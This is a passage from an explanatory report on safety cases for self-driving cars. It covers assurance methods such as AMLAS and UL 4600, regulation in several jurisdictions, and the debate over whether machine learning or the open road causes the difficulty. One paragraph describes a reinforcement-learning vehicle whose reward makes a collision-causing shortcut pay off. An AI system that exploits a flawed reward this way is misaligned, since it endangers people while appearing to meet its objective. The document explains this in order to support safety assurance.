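| Images represent what the car's camera will see | Established that the two cameras had comparable performance and identical resolution | German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. Does the detector depend on position? |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed irrelevant German signs | Which British signs are missing? |
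| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | How many boxes did they check? Even 300 without an error would only rule out an error rate above 1%. |
| Every UK sign appears equally often | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs | Does the car need to tell the merged signs apart? |
| Samples cover every viable combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added artificial images | Does the artificial rain look like real rain to the network? |

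The missing British signs are a serious gap for a general sign detector, because removing German signs from the data does not add British ones. The gap matters less for detecting stop signs, since both countries use the same red octagon.

The engineers then adapt a network from a self-driving truck and train many candidates. They set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, discard the candidates that fall short of the targets, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. Because the best of many candidates may have scored well partly by luck, the final verification uses a separate dataset, created by people who did not develop the network.

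This dataset includes extra images of conditions at the allowed limits and of difficult combinations, such as fog with low light and a partly hidden sign. When a tool called DeepCert added increasing amounts of artificial haze, the selected network kept its mean average precision at 0.90 or higher until the haze setting reached 0.5.

The detector is supposed to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. To relate the setting of 0.5 to that aim, engineers need to know what density of real fog it represents and how well people recognise signs in such fog. Hu and colleagues' experiments on human vision suggest how to measure the latter.

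Hawkins divides the safety argument into five parts, covering the safety requirements, the targets for the network, the data, the choice of model and the verification. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each part and the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, confident that all five are sound. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Such percentages are judgements, but the calculation shows why an argument can leave considerable doubt about its conclusion even when each part is convincing.

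### AMLAS and UL 4600

Hawkins's example resembles AMLAS, the University of York's guidance for learned components. Four documents now cover overlapping parts of the problem.

| Document | What it covers | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMLAS (2021) | One learned component, usually trained on labelled examples | Engineers build an argument in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. |
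| AMLAS-RL (2025) | A component that learns by trial and reward | Engineers adapt the stages and repeat them as training proceeds. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in production road vehicles | Engineers follow a lifecycle that connects with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. |
| UL 4600 (2020, later revised) | A complete autonomous product and its operation | Developers write a safety case, check it against long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and have independent assessors review it. |

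AMLAS-RL, introduced in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, extends the method to *reinforcement learning*, in which a component tries actions and receives rewards. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything. The vehicle's own actions determine what it experiences, so engineers have no fixed set of labelled images to inspect and have to examine the simulator and the rewards instead. Suppose the vehicle loses one point per second and ten points for hitting an obstacle. A shortcut that saves 15 seconds but causes a collision would then give it a net gain of five points, so even faultless training would produce a dangerous vehicle.

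UL 4600 has the widest scope. A developer could use AMLAS for a detector and include the result in a UL 4600 safety case, along with arguments about maintenance, remote staff and the company's safety culture. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum detector score, so developers have to propose and defend their own limits.

### Well structured and wrong

A safety case can have every required section and still be wrong. In an accident that did not involve machine learning, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work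 largely as paperwork.

A developer who sets out to show that a car is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. UL 4600's independent review and lists of pitfalls can reduce this bias, but assessors can also overlook a hazard that nobody has listed. There is little direct evidence that vehicles with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar vehicles without them. Researchers would struggle to obtain it because companies that write good safety cases probably differ in other ways.

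SMIRK, the experimental braking system, shows that a sound safety argument can have a narrow scope. Its developers published a complete safety case based on AMLAS, but it concludes only that the system is safe in the simulator. They set the accuracy target at 93%, though a different team could reasonably have chosen 90% or 97%. Reviewers can see such choices because of how a safety case is structured, but they still have to decide whether they agree with them.

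A safety case is more useful if it names the observations that would prove it wrong. A developer might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, and commit to reconsidering the safety case if the recorded rate is higher. UL 4600 calls such measures *safety performance indicators*. They make part of the safety case a prediction that outsiders can check, if the developer publishes the number of encounters as well as the number of violations.

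### What regulators require

Regulators increasingly ask for safety cases, but in December 2026 whether one was required still depended on where a car drove. In June the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems, credible test environments and continuous monitoring, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The overall standard is the driving of a competent and careful human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

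The forum adopted the rules in two forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country may decline if it gives its reason in writing. The other, Regulation 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) shows that Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July. Countries had six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the rules but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

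The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management system, which cover much of what a safety case covers. A 2026 amendment added specifications for automated valet parking.

Britain requires a safety case for its driverless pilots. The UK Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) defines one as structured documentation that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system meets its requirements and is free from unreasonable risk. The permit scheme for passenger services was due to begin on 15 May 2026. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the full Automated Vehicles Act to come into force from late 2027.

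For that later stage, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles, based on how a careful and competent person drives. One is that cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so it would matter whether a detector misses more children than adults. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British pilot schemes will be too small to produce statistically significant results soon, police data are unreliable in some areas, and collision figures are available only after a car is on the road. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for entry, but without a numerical target, officials must judge when the behaviour they observe is careful enough.

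The United States had no general federal requirement for a safety case in mid-2026. A bill for self-driving trucks and buses would require a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, before any vote by the full House (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The wider SELF DRIVE Act would make manufacturers prepare safety cases and give regulators access to them (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). Under the draft discussed in January, manufacturers could certify their own safety cases (Smart Cities Dive). NHTSA was still considering the subject in October, when it sent the UN working group a paper that listed the safety case as a potential chapter (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

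California went further in April by requiring manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case before commercial deployment, as its Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Draft wording in the department's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* required evidence on AI safety as well as hardware faults, hazards that arise without a fault, cybersecurity and operation. The department may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

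California also requires manufacturers of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's comparison was about four per million miles, so the test miles cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The state's reviewers therefore have to rely mainly on the rest of the safety case.

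## Is machine learning the cause, or the open road?

If machine learning causes most of these difficulties, developers have good reason to use less of it. But if the main cause is the endless variety of traffic, a car that runs on hand-written rules would face most of them too. Koopman emphasises the damage machine learning does to established safety engineering, and Nolte and colleagues have replied that the open road is the deeper problem.

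### Why machine learning "breaks the Vee"

In the abstract of the 2017 keynote talk *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman (2018) argues that nobody can test a system for long enough to show that it almost never fails, so safety standards focus on how engineers develop it. Testing then confirms that they followed the process properly, but does not measure safety directly.

With a trained network, engineers cannot trace a requirement through the design to a test. Koopman writes that they usually know what the network will do with an input it has seen, but they have to test at least some other inputs to find out. In a LinkedIn post reproduced on the page *ai safety*, he adds that training removes a human check. A programmer told to make a car brake when a collision is "imminent" can ask what that means, but a training algorithm optimises whatever score it is given.

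The argument is strongest in statistical form. Koopman treats careful engineering as the source of a strong *prior*, a justified belief before testing that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how much this matters. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it. If they considered every failure rate equally plausible at the start, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

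n / (n + t)

After 10,000 hours of testing, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 100,000. If the engineers had examined the design and were already 95% confident that it contained no dangerous faults, the chance of surviving another 100,000 hours would be at least 96%, whatever failure rate any faults would cause.

Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, because the chance was already at least 95% before anyone ran a test. Engineers who cannot justify the 95% therefore cannot make up for it with a feasible amount of testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) find that prior knowledge could also make road tests much more informative, if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody currently understands learned components well enough to provide those grounds.

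### The open road

Nolte and colleagues, who work at a German university and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, agree that careful engineering should supply the prior, but they deny that machine learning alone prevents it from doing so. They think the root cause of the difficulty, for driving systems in general, is that developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet.

In their hypothetical example, a car is passing a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. Its developers had never specified that parked vehicles can hide people. A hand-written planner based on that specification could make the same mistake as a learned one. Once engineers notice the gap, they can require either planner to allow for hidden areas. For a learned component, they also have to require training data in which those areas are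 labelled.

Conventional software can fail this way even in a closed factory. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells Nancy Leveson's 1986 account of a computer-controlled chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the software was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The system engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst. The software left the valve alone, and the reactor overheated. Engineers could have traced every line of that code to a requirement, even though the programmers had misunderstood one.

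Koopman accepts much of this. His 2017 abstract lists incomplete requirements and machine learning as separate challenges, and *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) points to changing and incompletely defined environments. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a seminar he helped to organise, concludes that better learning algorithms alone cannot solve the problem.

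The remaining disagreement is over how far engineers could restore the prior by describing the road and the car's required behaviour more carefully. Nolte and colleagues want engineers to do this before choosing a technology. That would improve the requirements, but engineers still could not trace them into a trained network. Nolte and colleagues accept that learned components have three problems of their own: opacity, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the need to show that a dataset's labels, mix of classes and coverage are good enough. They attribute the sensitivity to the same complexity that lets a network fit almost any pattern.

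The two causes are also hard to separate, because developers use machine learning largely because they cannot write down what every pedestrian looks like. Learned components are much easier to check when their inputs are few and have a clear meaning, as in the tiny ACAS Xu networks for aircraft. Engineers can also sometimes simplify the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle on its own isolated track would not need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings.

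### What counts as AI

Anyone who wants to know whether AI causes more failures has to decide which systems count as AI. Nolte and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for covering any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. They argue that this description fits any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules. They have a similar objection to ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology whose definition covers engineered systems that generate outputs for objectives that people set.

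They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, where an AI model makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

The choice of definition affects even the conventional radar unit in SMIRK, the experimental braking system. Read literally, ISO/IEC 22989 covers this unit because the unit produces a decision for an objective that people set, but ISO/PAS 8800 does not, because people wrote the unit's whole rule. Both definitions cover SMIRK's trained pedestrian detector.

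The criticism of the AI Act is somewhat overstated. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, excludes systems that operate automatically using only rules defined by people. But the broader definitions could require a manufacturer to apply AI standards to conventional software. They would also make a count of "AI failures" useless for comparing learned components with hand-written ones.

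### Two pedestrian detectors

A system built from readable rules can still behave unpredictably. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" from large collections of hand-written rules. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that individually reasonable rules could contradict each other or leave gaps when combined, and that this contributed to the decline of such systems.

A hand-coded pedestrian detector would have similar weaknesses. The table compares a trained network with a hypothetical hand-coded detector that reports a person wherever it finds an upright outline at least twice as tall as it is wide.

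| Difficulty | Hand-coded detector | Learned detector | Verdict and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete requirements | Programmers decide which outlines count as people. | The choice of images and labels decides it. | **Shared.** Nobody can fully describe a pedestrian. |
| Rare events | Programmers write no rule for a case they never imagined. | The training data contain few or no examples. | **Shared.** The rare events come from the street. |
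| Traceability | Engineers can find the rule that rejected a person and the requirement behind it. | The answer depends on millions of parameters. | **New.** No requirement leads to a particular parameter. |
| Biased samples | Programmers may set the limit using pictures of adults. | The data shape nearly all of the behaviour. | **Worse with learning.** Data determine far more than one limit. |
| Sensitivity to small changes | A ratio of 1.99 fails and 2.01 passes. | A change too slight to see can reverse the answer. | **Worse with learning.** Engineers do not know where the limits are. |
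| Side effects of repair | Lowering the limit to 1.8 affects only outlines with ratios from 1.8 to 2. | Retraining can change the answer for any image. | **Worse with learning.** Engineers cannot work out in advance what will change. |

In the last row, a wheelchair user who is 130 centimetres tall and 70 wide has a ratio of 1.86, so the hand-coded detector misses them. Lowering the limit to 1.8 lets it find them, but it then also reports a litter bin 110 centimetres tall and 60 wide. This repair has a side effect, as retraining might, but an engineer can calculate exactly which outlines it affects.

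Nolte and colleagues treat dataset properties and sensitivity as specific to AI, but conventional software has milder versions of both. Shaw describes how a flawed configuration file sent out by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. The company first explained, in essence, that it had validated the code months earlier and had now changed only data. As an example of sensitivity without machine learning, Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop describe a robot's arm that swung round dangerously when it received "infinity" as a joint angle.

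Repairs to conventional software can also have effects elsewhere. Shaw reports that fixing a bug in software for measuring silicon wafers could cause new errors, because users of its data had already compensated for the bug. Chambers (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that changing either a line of code or a network parameter invalidates any safety claim based on past operating hours. That is too strict when engineers can show that a change's effects are isolated, but they can rarely show this for a retrained network.

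The table also makes the hand-coded detector look better than it is, because a single rule would be useless in traffic. A usable detector would need many interacting rules, and engineers would struggle to predict their combined effect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that programs can find lane markings without machine learning, but that these may be hard to verify too.

Traceability matters most in this comparison because engineers rely on it to find and limit the other problems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites an assessment which found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models. Most methods do apply, but the count gives a minor coding guideline as much weight as a method on which the whole safety argument depends.

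### Easier to inspect, but worse at detecting people

Machine learning replaced hand-written rules in perception because the rules worked badly. Even Koopman (2023), in *"AI" and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists "impressive effectiveness compared to older techniques" among the advantages of machine learning.

It is hard to find a clean comparison of pedestrian detection with and without machine learning, because the successful early detectors already combined hand-designed descriptions of shape with a trained classifier. On the Caltech pedestrian benchmark, a well-known detector of this type from 2005 missed about 68% of pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. By 2016, the best detectors using neural networks missed fewer than 10%. This is a very large improvement, although better training data explain part of it and neither figure measures the performance of a complete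 car.

Suppose a hand-coded detector misses 300 of 1,000 pedestrians and a learned one misses 20. Even if engineers proved that the first follows its rules, it would still miss 300. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as a compromise, in which rule-based methods are often easier to verify but learned ones typically cope better with larger problems.

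Koopman's argument is about what engineers can justify before they release a car, so better performance does not answer it. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that a driving system with learned components can perform well, but the company needed millions of miles on public roads to establish this.

### Evidence that could settle the question

If opacity is the main problem, cars should often fail in situations that the requirements covered and the training data included. If the open road is the main problem, most failures should involve situations nobody had written down, and hand-coded components should fail in them too.

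Published root causes would show which pattern is more common, but Waymo left the cause blank in its recall reports. For each failure, an investigator would need to know:

- whether a written requirement covered the situation;
- whether the part that failed was trained or followed rules that people wrote;
- how many similar examples the training data contained;
- whether an earlier version had handled the situation correctly.

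The school-bus defect shows why all four answers matter. The requirement to wait was well known, but Waymo's engineers may not have foreseen how the software would break it, and the company has not said whether a trained network caused the defect.

Investigators would also need a narrower definition of a training failure than Koopman's in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He writes that unless a car's equipment is defective, any mistake means by definition that the car met something it was under-trained on. By that definition, even the one-second braking delay that Uber's engineers deliberately added before the Tempe crash would count as a gap in training.

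Developers could learn more by rerunning failures in a simulator with the detector's output replaced by the true position of every object. If the car still fails, the cause lies in planning, control or the requirements. If it succeeds, the cause was perception, and developers would then have to run a hand-coded detector on the same images to find out whether *learning* caused the failure, since that detector might have made the same mistake.

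Koopman also writes that retraining may fail to correct a mistake, and he speculates that end-to-end networks are the reason. A company could test this part of his case by using its repair records to compare how often code changes and retraining fixed the original fault, and how often each broke something that had worked. If 10% of code changes and 20% of retrainings caused new errors, about 200 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
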